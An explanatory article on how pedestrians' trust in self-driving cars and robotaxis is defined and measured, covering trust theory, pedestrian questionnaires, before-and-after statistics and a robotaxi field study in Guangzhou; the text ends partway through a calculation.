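# How Pedestrians Come to Trust Self-Driving Cars by Meeting Them on the Road

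## What it means for a pedestrian to trust a self-driving car

An autonomous vehicle (AV) drives itself. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and a Level 4 vehicle needs no human driver within its operating area. Robotaxis, which are AVs that carry paying passengers on public roads, are the Level 4 vehicles that pedestrians are most likely to meet. Psychologists studied trust in automatic machinery well before such cars existed, mostly among the people who operate it. Pedestrians are a newer subject, and the older theory doesn't fit them easily because they have to walk in front of the machine but don't operate it.

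Suppose a woman wants to cross a two-lane street at an uncontrolled crossing, where there is no traffic light to show who goes first. A robotaxi approaches with nobody in the driver's seat. She has to judge whether the car has detected her, whether it will stop, whether it will leave her enough room and stay put until she reaches the other side, and when she can step out. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues, 2019) lists much the same questions. The law offers limited help because, as the paper notes, right of way at crossings without signals differs from state to state in the United States.

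*The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists eye contact, gestures and voice as ways drivers and pedestrians agree on who goes first. Without a driver, a pedestrian has to rely on the car's distance, whether it is slowing, and its brake lights, indicators and horn. Some AVs also have an external display (eHMI), which uses a light, text or symbol to show people the vehicle's mode or intention, though in 2019 Jayaraman and colleagues could not point to a standard design.

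The same paper describes an experiment by Fuest and others in which the driver hid in a car-seat costume so that participants would believe the car drove itself. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz study. Pedestrians could generally tell from the car's motion alone whether it was going to stop. They want the car to yield, which means slowing or stopping to let them cross, and seeing it yield is also their best evidence that it will let them cross.

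### Trusting, feeling safe and stepping out

For a pedestrian, trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to the vehicle, in the expectation that it will act safely. This adapts a 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, Lee and See describe that definition as the most widely used, but they prefer a slightly different one, that trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when things are uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They call trust an attitude because, following the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they hold that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour, with other influences at work along the way. Trust is then only one of the things that can affect behaviour. Willingness is a little closer to behaviour than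 an attitude is, but neither definition treats crossing the road as trust in itself, since a man who is late for work may run in front of a car he doesn't trust at all.

Perceived safety and receptivity are closely related to trust. Perceived safety is how safe a person feels in a given encounter, which may differ from how safe it is. Receptivity is a pedestrian's readiness to accept AVs on the streets they use. People can score high on one of these and low on another. In a virtual reality experiment, *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), 81.5% of participants believed that AVs improve safety and intended to travel in them, yet only 36% fully trusted the vehicles' safety in operation and their behaviour towards others on the road. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), which used videos, also found that general trust in the technology did not fully match people's attitudes to crossing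 in front of it.

The clearest case of people's actions not matching their trust comes from an experiment by Jayaraman and colleagues, also in virtual reality. Thirty people, nearly all of them students, wore a headset and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. They carried numbered balls across a street full of driverless cars, a task that disguised the researchers' interest in the crossing itself. They did this with and without a traffic light and with three styles of driving, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of the six combinations. The researchers expected trusting people to cross closer to the cars, sooner, and at a slower walk. With more trust, people did let the cars come nearer, and they also spent more time jaywalking. But they waited longer before stepping out, and their walking speed showed no relation to their trust.

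Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that people who trusted the cars waited longer because they felt less hurried. Traffic lights may also explain the longer waits, because the analysis used the average trust in each condition, trust was higher where there was a light, and people at a light tend to wait for it to change. Under either explanation, shorter waits went with lower trust, so an observer who took a short wait as a sign of trust would have been wrong.

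### What the trust rests on

Lee and See divide the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done. For example, the last four robotaxis a pedestrian met may have stopped for her. Process is how the machine works and whether that suits the situation. She might know that the car's sensors cover every direction at once, or that its software follows the traffic code. Purpose is why someone built the machine. Lee and See note that a machine has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, so her trust may also depend on her opinion of the company.

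These grounds for trust can support each other, since a pedestrian who repeatedly sees a car stop well can infer that the mechanism behind the stops is sound. Trust tends to be stable when it has several grounds and can be fragile when it has only one. This should concern anyone who hopes to build trust through encounters alone, because an encounter at a crossing shows how the car performs and very little else.

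Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's abilities and distrust falls short of them, so more trust is not always better. *Examining pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles based on attributes of trust*, an interview study that used virtual reality, gives the example of a pedestrian who overtrusts AVs by believing they will always stop for him. Lee and See also want trust to be specific, varying with the function and the moment. In 2020 Wang and colleagues judged that AVs had trouble with pedestrians hidden from view. On that evidence, a pedestrian whose trust was specific would have stepped out readily from an open kerb but hesitated between two parked vans. A single rating of "trust in self-driving cars" cannot capture this difference.

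Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a later review also titled *Trust in automation*, start from the person instead of the machine. They reviewed 101 papers containing 127 studies and found that trust varied in three layers. Dispositional trust is someone's long-standing tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience of that particular system.

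*Examining pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles based on attributes of trust* applies the layers of trust to pedestrians, using a model by Zhou and others. Age, gender and culture shape a pedestrian's disposition to trust. A traffic signal, the behaviour of other people at the kerb, or the pedestrian's mood and attention can change situational trust. Learned trust has an initial part, held before a person ever meets an AV, and a dynamic part, which changes during encounters. Any lasting increase in trust from crossing in front of robotaxis has to be in learned trust. Somebody who gives a higher trust score because the street was quiet, or because a friendly researcher stood nearby, may not have learned anything about the car.

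Hoff and Bashir included only experiments in which people interacted with an automated system to achieve a goal, and they call those people operators. Applying their layers of trust to pedestrians is reasonable, but it goes beyond the experiments they reviewed.

The idea that trust grows through use calls for even more caution. Lee and See cite Muir and Moray (1996) for it. Their paper, *Trust in automation. Part II*, reports two experiments with a simulated industrial process, in which operators could leave the work to the automation or do it by hand. Operators used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Their trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it did not harm the system's overall performance. However, trust "changed very little"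 with experience itself, apart from a few notable exceptions.

The experiments support the idea of steady growth in trust less than its popularity suggests. Lee and See mainly conclude from them that people must, in most cases, rely on automation before their trust in it can grow. Distrust can therefore sustain itself, because someone who never relies on a machine has little chance to see it work. This doesn't establish whether trust grows once people do rely on automation, or by how much, and researchers have to measure that for pedestrians.

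### Trust as successful prediction

Jayaraman and colleagues also draw on uncertainty reduction theory. According to this theory, people who meet lack the information to predict each other's behavior, and their trust grows as they become less uncertain. They get information by talking if they can, and otherwise by watching or asking third parties. A pedestrian can't talk to a robotaxi, so she watches it. *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020) makes the same connection for crossings without signals, where people trust a vehicle less when it is harder to tell whether it will stop.

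The theory predicts that pedestrians will trust a car that brakes early more than one that brakes late, because early braking gives them information sooner. It also predicts that driving style will matter less where there is a traffic light, because people expect AVs to obey the light, which gives them a second source of information. *Trust in AV* (Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues, 2018) reported this pattern in virtual reality. Driving style was a major influence on trust at crossings without signals but had little impact at crossings with them. The fuller 2019 paper reports the same interaction. This suggests that on real streets, a robotaxi's driving affects trust most at crossings without signals.

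Predictability isn't enough for trust, though. A car that never stops for anyone is perfectly predictable, but nobody would trust it to let them cross. Pedestrians also have to welcome what they predict the car will do. In the virtual street, the defensive car slowed for a person waiting to cross, while the aggressive car drove on at full speed, so the aggressive car was both less obliging and harder to read. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences reduced trust in it. Lee and See report some separate support for predictability from older work on industrial automation, where a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large fault of constant size.

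### Why a passenger is a poor guide

Much of the research on trust in self-driving cars has been about passengers. A passenger has booked the ride and can decline the next one. She is protected by a seat belt and the body of the car, usually has a screen that shows where the car is heading, and has perhaps twenty minutes to decide whether to trust it.

A pedestrian shares her street with self-driving cars whether or not she has agreed to it. She is unprotected, and she has to decide quickly whether to cross. In the virtual street that Jayaraman and colleagues built, cars approached at 35 miles an hour (about 56 km/h), and the most cautious of them began reacting to a pedestrian from 50 metres away, a distance a car covers in a little over three seconds at that speed.

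Distrust can also limit people's opportunities to observe automation, though less so for pedestrians than for operators. An operator who distrusts an automatic controller switches to manual and, as Lee and See point out, can then no longer observe how the controller behaves. A pedestrian who distrusts a robotaxi may hang back until it has gone by, and never find out whether it would have stopped for her. But she can also safely watch from the pavement as it stops for somebody else, so she may learn a good deal about these cars without relying on them. Most existing questionnaires on trust in automation are written from the user's standpoint, and *Examining pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles based on attributes of trust* warns that trust may develop differently in pedestrians, who have to interact with the system without using it.

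### Where robotaxis run in late 2026

How often pedestrians meet self-driving cars depends on how many are on the road. The available US figures are for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. At the start of September 2026, Waymo began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas and cites Bloomberg's estimates of fleet sizes, about which Waymo says little. Bloomberg estimates that there are more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver and San Antonio. A pedestrian may therefore meet several in a day in San Francisco but go weeks without meeting one in Denver.

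On 14 October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now hail a ride. Two weeks later, Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the service had also expanded its coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area.

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September in California alone, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Ride counts are an imperfect measure of how often pedestrians meet the cars, because nearly half the miles Waymo now drives are without a passenger, and pedestrians meet empty cars too. Commercial robotaxis also run in Guangzhou, in southern China, where researchers had pedestrians cross a public road in front of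 the cars and found that they trusted the cars more afterwards than before.

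## How trust is measured before and after an encounter

Researchers who report that people trusted self-driving cars more after an encounter usually mean that the same people scored higher on a questionnaire after it than before. Whether the higher scores show a rise in trust depends on the questions and on what else happened between the two sittings.

### Trust scales

The simplest trust scale is a single rating, such as the score from 1 to 7 that Jayaraman and colleagues collected after each condition in their virtual street. Answering takes seconds, so researchers can repeat the question often. But each person decides what "trust" means, and there are no other questions to offset a careless answer.

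Longer scales spread that risk over several statements. Jian and others published a common one in 2000 for automated systems in general. People rate its twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is reliable", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers subtract each answer to the five distrust statements from 8, so a 2 for "deceptive" becomes a 6, and then average all twelve scores.

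One of the favourable statements is "I am familiar with the system". A pedestrian who spends twenty minutes crossing in front of robotaxis will become familiar with them whether or not she trusts them. If her answer to that statement rises from 1 to 5 and her other eleven answers do not change, her trust score rises by a third of a point.

Scales like this are also written for users, not pedestrians. None of the twelve statements covers whether the car has noticed a pedestrian at the kerb or will stay stopped until she has crossed. Even so, studies of pedestrians mostly borrow their trust scales. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) adapted a six-point scale from earlier work on trust in automation for the Guangzhou experiment in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*.

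### Two questionnaires written for pedestrians

In the Mississippi State University dissertation *Pedestrians' Receptivity Toward Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, Deb (2017) developed the two questionnaires that pedestrian studies most often use alongside a trust scale. The Pedestrian Receptivity Questionnaire for Fully Autonomous Vehicles (PRQF) is about AVs. The Pedestrian Behavior Questionnaire (PBQ), which Deb adapted from a French scale, is about how a person walks in any kind of traffic. People answer the PRQF from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the PBQ from 1 (very infrequently or never) to 6 (very often or always). Each subscale score is the average of its items.

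| Subscale | Items | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| PRQF Safety | 4 | AVs will make the roads safer |
| PRQF Interaction | 8 | I would feel safe crossing in front of AVs |
| PRQF Compatibility | 3 | The road infrastructure is ready for AVs |
| PBQ Violations | 4 | I cross when the pedestrian light is red |
| PBQ Errors | 4 | I cross between vehicles stopped in a jam |
| PBQ Lapses | 4 | I forget to look because my mind is elsewhere |
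| PBQ Aggressive behaviours | 4 | I cross very slowly to annoy a driver |
| PBQ Positive behaviours | 4 | I thank a driver who stops for me |

The PBQ rows describe its 20-item short version; a longer version has 36 items. The PRQF began with 16 statements, but one, about mental effort, did not fit any subscale.

Deb tested the PRQF on 482 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online work platform. Their answers show why the subscales need to stay separate. About 66% agreed that AVs can correctly detect pedestrians, but only 42% would be comfortable if someone they loved crossed in front of one. Deb also described a driverless car approaching a crossing without signals and offered five responses, from refusing to cross to crossing with full confidence. The Interaction score predicted the choice best, which makes it the most useful subscale for a study of crossing.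 The Safety score also helped, but Compatibility added practically nothing. A weakness of the test is that it compares questionnaire answers with what people say they would do, and Deb acknowledges that they may behave differently on the road.

The Interaction subscale also contains all three statements that Deb wrote to capture trust, so any correlation between Interaction scores and trust scores is partly a correlation of trust with itself. About 24% of respondents agreed with one of these statements, that they would feel more comfortable checking email while crossing in front of an AV than in front of an ordinary car. Agreement raises the score, though Lee and See might well call it overtrust, and the PRQF can't distinguish trust from overtrust.

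Using the PRQF both before and after an encounter poses another difficulty. Respondents must first suppose that AVs will soon arrive in their area, and many of the statements they then rate begin "I would". People who have never met an AV have to imagine their answers, while those who have just crossed in front of one several times answer from memory. Chang and colleagues avoided this by giving the PRQF only afterwards, so they couldn't use it to measure change.

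Researchers give the PBQ only once, before the encounter, because they don't expect twenty minutes at a crossing to change how often someone jaywalks. They use it to see whether careless and considerate walkers respond differently to self-driving cars. Among 425 US respondents, the Violations, Errors and Aggressive scores each predicted what people said they would do in a matching imaginary situation.

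The Positive subscale did not, and it is also the least reliable. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the items in a group, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The other four subscales of the short version score between 0.73 and 0.87, but Positive scores only 0.58. Its items, which include thanking a driver and walking in single file on a narrow pavement, may not reflect the same habit.

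Its scoring is also easy to misread. A high total PBQ score means riskier walking, so researchers have to reverse the Positive items when they calculate it. On a six-point scale, they usually subtract each answer from 7, so someone who always thanks drivers gets a 1. But in Deb's own tables of subscale scores, a high Positive score means considerate behaviour, and the total is the sum of the other four subscales minus Positive. Chang and colleagues interpret a high Positive score as a lack of consideration. The same sign for "Positive" could therefore have opposite meanings in two studies.

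The Errors subscale is flawed because it partly measures trust in traffic. Its four-item short version includes an item about crossing in front of oncoming vehicles in the belief that they will stop. If people with high Errors scores also trust AVs more, carelessness could explain this, but some of them may just expect any vehicle to stop, with or without a human driver.

### A scale for pedestrians' trust

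Researchers at the University of Nottingham have tried to develop a new trust scale for pedestrians. *Examining pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles based on attributes of trust* identified eight attributes of trust from interviews with 36 people in China who had just met AVs in virtual reality. *Development of a measurement instrument for pedestrians' initial trust in automated vehicles* (2024) followed with a survey of 436 pedestrians and a questionnaire called PITQA.

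PITQA covers seven constructs. Four appear in older work: a person's propensity to trust, the vehicle's perceived reliability and competence, its perceived predictability, and familiarity. The other three, authority/subversion, care/harm and sanctity/degradation, come from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of human morality. Sheridan proposed in 2019 that this account could be used to judge intelligent machines. On this view, people may hold a car to moral standards as well as technical ones, for instance by expecting it to obey traffic rules.

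Scoring each construct separately could be very useful in a before-and-after study, because a single average would hide differences in how they change. Watching a car stop ten times should greatly change a person's view of its predictability but barely affect her general propensity to trust. If both rose equally, that would suggest she had become more generous with her answers.

PITQA, however, measures initial trust, meaning trust among people with little exposure to AVs. The researchers expect it to help track trust over time, but that requires the questions to work the same way before and after an encounter, and familiarity will rise with exposure here, as it does on the older scale. Newer questionnaires don't always fill this gap. *Development and validation of the Automated Vehicle Acceptance Questionnaire for Pedestrians (AVAQ-P)* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2025) presents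 a questionnaire about acceptance, which, like receptivity, is related to trust but distinct from it.

### Buttons, gaps and waiting times

People answer questionnaires after the encounter, when they may have forgotten how they felt with the car twenty metres away. A button can record those feelings as they happen. *Randomised versus fixed trial order in repeated exposure VR studies* (Alam and Bazilinskyy, 2026) describes a virtual reality experiment in which participants stood at a kerb as a self-driving car approached and squeezed a trigger whenever it would have felt unsafe to start crossing. The equipment sampled the trigger 50 times a second. In other experiments, including one in Darmstadt, people instead hold a button for as long as crossing feels safe.

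On average, people squeezed the trigger for about 34% of the time until the car had passed. Such a record can show when a braking car becomes reassuring, which no questionnaire can do. But it measures only how safe people feel in one encounter. The car did not yield in half of the trials, and even someone who trusted it completely would have squeezed the trigger as it drove past, because stepping out then would have been dangerous. Participants also stayed on the kerb, so they never had to make themselves vulnerable to the car.

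The accepted gap, the time between two passing vehicles that a pedestrian judges long enough to cross in, is closer to a decision. People who trust the vehicles more might accept shorter gaps. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 603 people in China. Participants first answered questions about their trust in automated trucks and their habits as pedestrians. They then watched a first-person video, made with virtual reality software, in which a line of nine automated trucks approached at 20 km/h with gaps that grew from 2 to 9 seconds, and pressed a button when they would cross. Finally, they rated how risky the crossing felt. The average accepted gap was 5.35 seconds, and about one person in ten accepted 3 seconds or less.

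The researchers fitted a structural equation model, which is a set of linked regressions, with coefficients in standard deviations. The direct path from trust to gap was −0.02, which they could not distinguish from zero. Trust did go with lower perceived risk (−0.17), however, and higher perceived risk went with longer gaps (0.49). Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect of trust:

−0.17 × 0.49 ≈ −0.08

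Trust affected the choice of gap only through perceived risk, and the effect was small. Someone one standard deviation above average in trust would accept a gap less than a tenth of a standard deviation shorter. If the same figures held for changes within a person, an encounter that raised trust by half a standard deviation would shorten the accepted gap by about 0.04 standard deviations, far too little for a study of ordinary size to detect. Habits had larger direct effects, which did not pass through trust. People who often broke traffic rules accepted shorter gaps (−0.16), and considerate walkers waited for longer ones (0.30).

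There are two reasons to be cautious about the causal explanation. Participants rated the risk after choosing a gap, so some may have adjusted the rating to fit their choice. The gaps also only ever grew, so anyone who wanted a long one had to wait for it, which means the accepted gap reflects both caution and patience. Neither problem affects the conclusion that accepted gaps can change while trust stays the same, and vice versa. Ye and colleagues also cite a virtual reality experiment by Nuñez Velasco and others (2019), in which participants who recognised the vehicle as automated reported more trust but were less inclined to cross in front of it.

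The time a person takes to step out can also reflect things other than trust. In Jayaraman and colleagues' virtual street, people waited longer when they trusted the cars more, but hurry, a traffic light or practice can change the waiting time too. By the tenth crossing, a participant knows where to stand and how the cars come round the bend, and she will probably set off sooner even if her opinion of the cars hasn't changed.

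### Eyes and skin

Researchers have also looked for physiological signs of trust, which people don't have to report or act on. Wang, Tran and Tomitsch, in *Physiological Measurements in Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Research*, searched the literature up to May 2024 and found only nine studies of pedestrians and automated vehicles that used physiological measures. Six tracked people's eyes, two recorded electrical activity in the brain, and one used a wristband that measured heart rate and skin conductance. Seven of the nine took place in a laboratory.

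Only one of them, by Jayaraman and colleagues, used gaze to measure trust. It timed how long pedestrians looked at approaching AVs, and according to the review this correlated strongly with the trust they reported. The natural interpretation is that people check less on what they trust, as Muir and Moray's operators did with their simulated plant. But the other studies used eye-tracking to see what attracts attention, which includes external displays, phones and other pedestrians. People will look longer at a car with a bright new display, and a researcher who treated long looks as distrust would conclude that the display had reduced trust, even if it had only drawn attention.

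Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly in response to something arousing. The study with the wristband used it to count how often different gesture displays stimulated seated participants. But skin conductance doesn't distinguish fear from delight. A pedestrian may sweat because she doubts that the robotaxi will stop, because she is thrilled to see one, or because she has crossed many times on a hot day. Walking on a real street also raises both heart rate and sweating. A drop in skin conductance over a session may mean only that the novelty has worn off.

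### The arithmetic of before and after

In a before-and-after design, researchers measure the same people twice and work with each person's change. If a man's trust score goes from 3.8 to 4.4, his paired difference is 0.6. This removes stable differences between people, since a habitual sceptic and a habitual enthusiast each serve as their own baseline. The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes:

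*d* = mean of (after − before) ÷ standard deviation of (after − before)

If trust rises by 0.4 points on average and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.8, then *d* is 0.5. The usual test statistic, *t*, is *d* multiplied by the square root of the number of participants. With 33 participants, as in Guangzhou, *t* = 0.5 × √33 ≈ 2.87, which is above the threshold of about 2.04 for significance at the 5% level.

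This *d* is the average change in trust divided by the standard deviation of the changes, rather than by the standard deviation of trust scores across people. If scores have the same standard deviation, *s*, before and after the encounter, and the two sets of scores correlate at *r*, the standard deviation of the changes is *s* × √(2(1 − *r*)). This equals *s* when *r* is 0.5 but only 0.63*s* when *r* is 0.8, so the same average rise in trust gives a *d* about 58% larger at the higher correlation. A large *d* may therefore mean that people's trust changed a lot, or that everyone's changed by similar amounts.

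Power is the chance that a study will find a significant result if an effect of a given size really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. A handy approximation for a paired test is that the smallest effect with 80% power is 2.8 divided by the square root of the number of people:

2.8 ÷ √33 ≈ 0.49

The exact calculation gives almost the same answer, 0.50, so a study of 33 people can fairly reliably detect a rise in trust of about half the standard deviation of the changes. If the true effect is 0.2, the chance of detecting it with 33 people is only about one in five, and the researchers would need about 200 people for 80% power.

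Small studies also tend to overstate effects. With 33 people, an observed *d* below about 0.35 is not significant. If the true effect is 0.2, any study of that size that finds a significant rise overstates the effect by at least three-quarters. Readers who see only the significant results will overestimate how much trust an encounter creates.

### What else can raise the second score

Even a large and significant rise may have little to do with the car, because several other things also happen between the two questionnaires.

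Participants who answer questions about trust in robotaxis, cross in front of robotaxis and then answer the same questions again may guess what the researchers hope to see, and many people like to give the answers they think are wanted. Jayaraman's study tried to disguise its purpose by having participants carry numbered balls across a virtual street. This is harder to do on a real road with a robotaxi company's car driving back and forth.

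Answering the same questions twice can also change the answers. After the first questionnaire, a pedestrian may watch the cars with its statements in mind. She may have picked the middle of the scale at first because she had no opinion, then feel the second time that she ought to have one. She may also rate autonomous vehicles in general the first time and the particular car that just stopped for her the second time.

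Regression to the mean can raise low scores even when trust hasn't changed. Any score partly reflects chance factors, such as a bad mood or a misread statement, that are unlikely to repeat. If the average is 4 both times and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.7, people who first score 2 will on average score 4 + 0.7 × (2 − 4) = 2.6 the next time. In an unselected group, high scorers' falls offset these gains, so the average stays the same. If researchers recruit people because they are wary of AVs, however, the average will tend to rise. In any group, the people who trusted least at first will tend to show the largest gains, which may not reflect any real change in trust.

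Crossing gets easier with practice, whether or not the cars drive themselves. Participants learn the width of the road, the timing of the traffic and, in virtual reality, how to move in a headset. Crossing then feels less risky to them, which may raise the trust they report in the cars.

Relief may also raise the trust that participants report after the encounters. Someone who has repeatedly stepped out in front of traffic and come to no harm may feel pleased with herself, the researchers and the car. This would be situational trust, not learned trust. A third questionnaire a few weeks later would help to distinguish the two, because the relief should have faded by then.

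### What a comparison group removes

Researchers can deal with much of this by having a second group do everything the same, except that the cars it meets are ordinary ones with human drivers. Both groups answer the same questions about AVs, before and after. Here is an example with invented scores on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed in front of AVs | 4.0 | 4.9 | +0.9 |
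| Crossed in front of ordinary cars | 4.1 | 4.6 | +0.5 |

The effect of meeting the AVs is the difference between the two changes:

(after − before with AVs) − (after − before with ordinary cars) = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

Without the comparison group, the researchers would have reported a 0.9 rise in trust. More than half of that rise also occurred in people who never met a self-driving car, so that part must have come from something the two groups shared, such as practice, relief or the repeated questions.

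Subtracting one group's change in trust from the other's isolates the effect of the AVs only if the groups would have changed equally without them, and random assignment is the best way to make that plausible. If the wary people all ended up in one group, regression to the mean would affect that group more. People who meet a robotaxi can also guess what the researchers hope to find more easily than people who meet ordinary taxis, so a desire to oblige may raise their scores more. A Wizard-of-Oz study can reduce this difference because both groups can meet the same model of car driven in the same way, with the driver hidden from one group and visible to the other. But the two groups still believe they met different kinds of car.

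Adding a comparison group also means a study needs many more participants. Researchers have to recruit the second group, and both groups must be larger because the difference between two changes is noisier than either change alone. For 80% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation of the changes, a before-and-after study needs 34 people with one group, but 128 with two (64 in each). That probably explains part of the appeal of single-group designs, especially on public roads, where every participant takes up a good deal of staff and vehicle time.

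### When the order of encounters looks like learning

Some studies measure people after every encounter instead of only at the beginning and end, and plot the answers as a learning curve. The order of the encounters may affect that curve, a problem Alam and Bazilinskyy examined by comparing two runs of their trigger experiment. Each participant went through 40 trials, one for every combination of four factors: whether the car yielded, whether its external display was on, whether the participant or another pedestrian stood first in the car's path, and how far apart the two stood. In one run, 50 people each had their own random order. In the other, 50 people all had the same computer-generated order.

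The two groups' average responses to the car were nearly identical. People with random orders marked crossing as unsafe 34.0% of the time, and people with the fixed order 34.2%. The groups differed on one rating, which was how much the distance to the other pedestrian had influenced them, but not reliably on how well they understood the car's intention. Researchers who wanted only these averages would have reached much the same conclusion from either group.

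After each trial, participants rated from 0 to 100 how well they had understood what the car intended. These ratings rose more steeply from early to late trials in the group with the fixed order. The steeper rise is not clear evidence that people were learning to read the car, because the fixed order happened to put more of the yielding trials early (a correlation of −0.36 with position in the session) and more of the trials with the display switched on late (0.41). Late trials therefore differed from early ones in content as well as in how much experience participants had. When Alam and Bazilinskyy replaced a trial's position with the number of relevant trials the person had already seen, the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

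The comparison isn't a clean experiment. The two runs took place at different times with different people, and the group with the fixed order was about three years younger on average. A different fixed order might also have distorted the trend more, less or in the other direction. The similar averages don't prove that order has no effect on them, since formal tests showed the effect of yielding to be equivalent in the two groups for only one of five measures. Still, position and content were correlated in the schedule itself, which is enough to make the apparent learning ambiguous.

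If the cars that brake early and gently come at the end of a session, trust will seem to grow with experience, and if they come at the beginning, it will seem to wear off. In virtual reality, researchers can prevent this by shuffling the trials separately for each person, or by using a balanced schedule in which every condition appears equally often at every stage. On a public road, they cannot control the order of the traffic.

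## The robotaxi experiment on a public road in Guangzhou

Chang and colleagues accepted that loss of control so they could study pedestrians in real traffic. They had 33 people walk back and forth over a zebra crossing where commercial robotaxis drive, and measured their trust in AVs before and after. Earlier studies had mostly used simulations or closed roads, and the researchers describe theirs as the first with robotaxis in commercial service.

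One of the researchers' concerns was that a pedestrian who doesn't trust an approaching self-driving car may hesitate at the kerb while the cautious car waits for her to decide, so neither moves. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and the researchers suspect that miscalibrated trust is one of its causes.

### Twenty minutes at a zebra crossing

The crossing is about 15 metres long and has no traffic light. It spans a straight two-way road that robotaxis share with ordinary cars, buses, lorries and non-motorised vehicles. The robotaxis in service came by at random, so Pony.ai supplied another Level 4 car that drove through the crossing repeatedly. A safety driver sat in the front of this car but never intervened. Every AV had a light on its roof to show that it was driving itself.

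The experimenter told participants that Pony.ai's car was fully unmanned. The software did all the driving, but a safety driver sat in the front. Anyone who looked through the windscreen could presumably see him, and may have found him reassuring or assumed that he was driving, so meeting this car was not quite the same as meeting one with nobody in the front.

The 19 men and 14 women who took part all lived nearby, and each received 120 yuan (about $16.50). Before the day of the experiment, they answered the PBQ, about their habits as pedestrians, and four questions about personal innovativeness, or openness to new technology. At the site, they first rated their trust after the experimenter had introduced the car and explained the task. If the introduction changed their opinion of the car, that change is mostly in the first score and not in the difference between the two scores.

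Participants then put on physiological sensors and stood quietly beside the road for a minute. For the next 20 minutes they crossed as many times as they could, judging for themselves when it was safe, while a drone filmed from 50 metres up. Afterwards they rested, rated their trust again and completed the PRQF, a questionnaire about their receptivity to AVs, for the first time.

At a walking pace of 1.3 metres a second, one crossing takes about 12 seconds, so a participant could cross at most about 100 times in 20 minutes. Waiting for traffic must have reduced the number, but the researchers don't report how often people crossed or how many AVs gave way to them. Two participants could have had very different amounts of experience with AVs in the same 20 minutes.

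The trust questions came from research on passengers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, give the version that the same laboratory used with people riding in Pony.ai's robotaxis. Its six statements, rated from 1 to 7, cover feeling safe in the car, thinking it safer than a human driver, trusting its decisions in most situations, refusing to take it in complex traffic or terrible weather, and being able to do other things instead of watching the road.

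Chang and colleagues call their adaptation a "6-point questionnaire", which may mean that it has six statements, not six possible answers. They don't print the wording they used with pedestrians. The statement about doing other things would be odd to keep, because a self-driving car is meant to let passengers stop watching the traffic, but a pedestrian who stops watching halfway across a road is in danger.

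### What the model found

The researchers analysed the scores with a mixed model, a regression that allows for the fact that each person supplied two trust scores. They started with timing (before or after the crossings), personal innovativeness, the three PRQF subscales and the five PBQ subscales. They also multiplied timing by each of the nine questionnaire scores, to see whether people with high scores changed more than people with low ones. That made 19 terms for 33 people. They then removed terms according to a criterion that penalises complexity, and five remained:

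| Term | Coefficient | Standard error | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | −0.56 | 0.43 | 1.74 | .2 |
| PRQF Interaction | 0.69 | 0.09 | 65.29 | <.001 |
| Timing × PRQF Interaction | −0.31 | 0.34 | 7.26 | .01 |
| PBQ Errors | 0.09 | 0.04 | 5.99 | .02 |
| PBQ Positive | 0.05 | 0.02 | 5.97 | .02 |

The PRQF's Interaction subscale, which mostly measures how safe and comfortable people feel crossing in front of AVs, was by far the strongest predictor of trust. Each extra point on it was associated with trust that was 0.69 higher before the crossings and 0.82 higher after them. These slopes differ significantly (p = .01), so trust also tended to change more favourably in people with higher Interaction scores.

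Chang and colleagues report that trust rose significantly overall, but they give no average trust scores, and the timing term in their model is not significant. This doesn't mean that trust stayed the same, because the model also contains timing multiplied by the Interaction score. The timing coefficient therefore describes the change in someone whose Interaction score is zero, which is impossible because the lowest score is 1. The researchers needed to test the change at the average Interaction score, but they don't report doing so.

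The slopes do allow a rough reconstruction of the change at scores people can actually have. The 0.69 in the table is the slope before the crossings, which suggests that "before" is the model's reference level and that the timing coefficient means after minus before. In that case:

change in trust ≈ −0.56 + (0.82 − 0.69) × Interaction = −0.56 + 0.13 × Interaction

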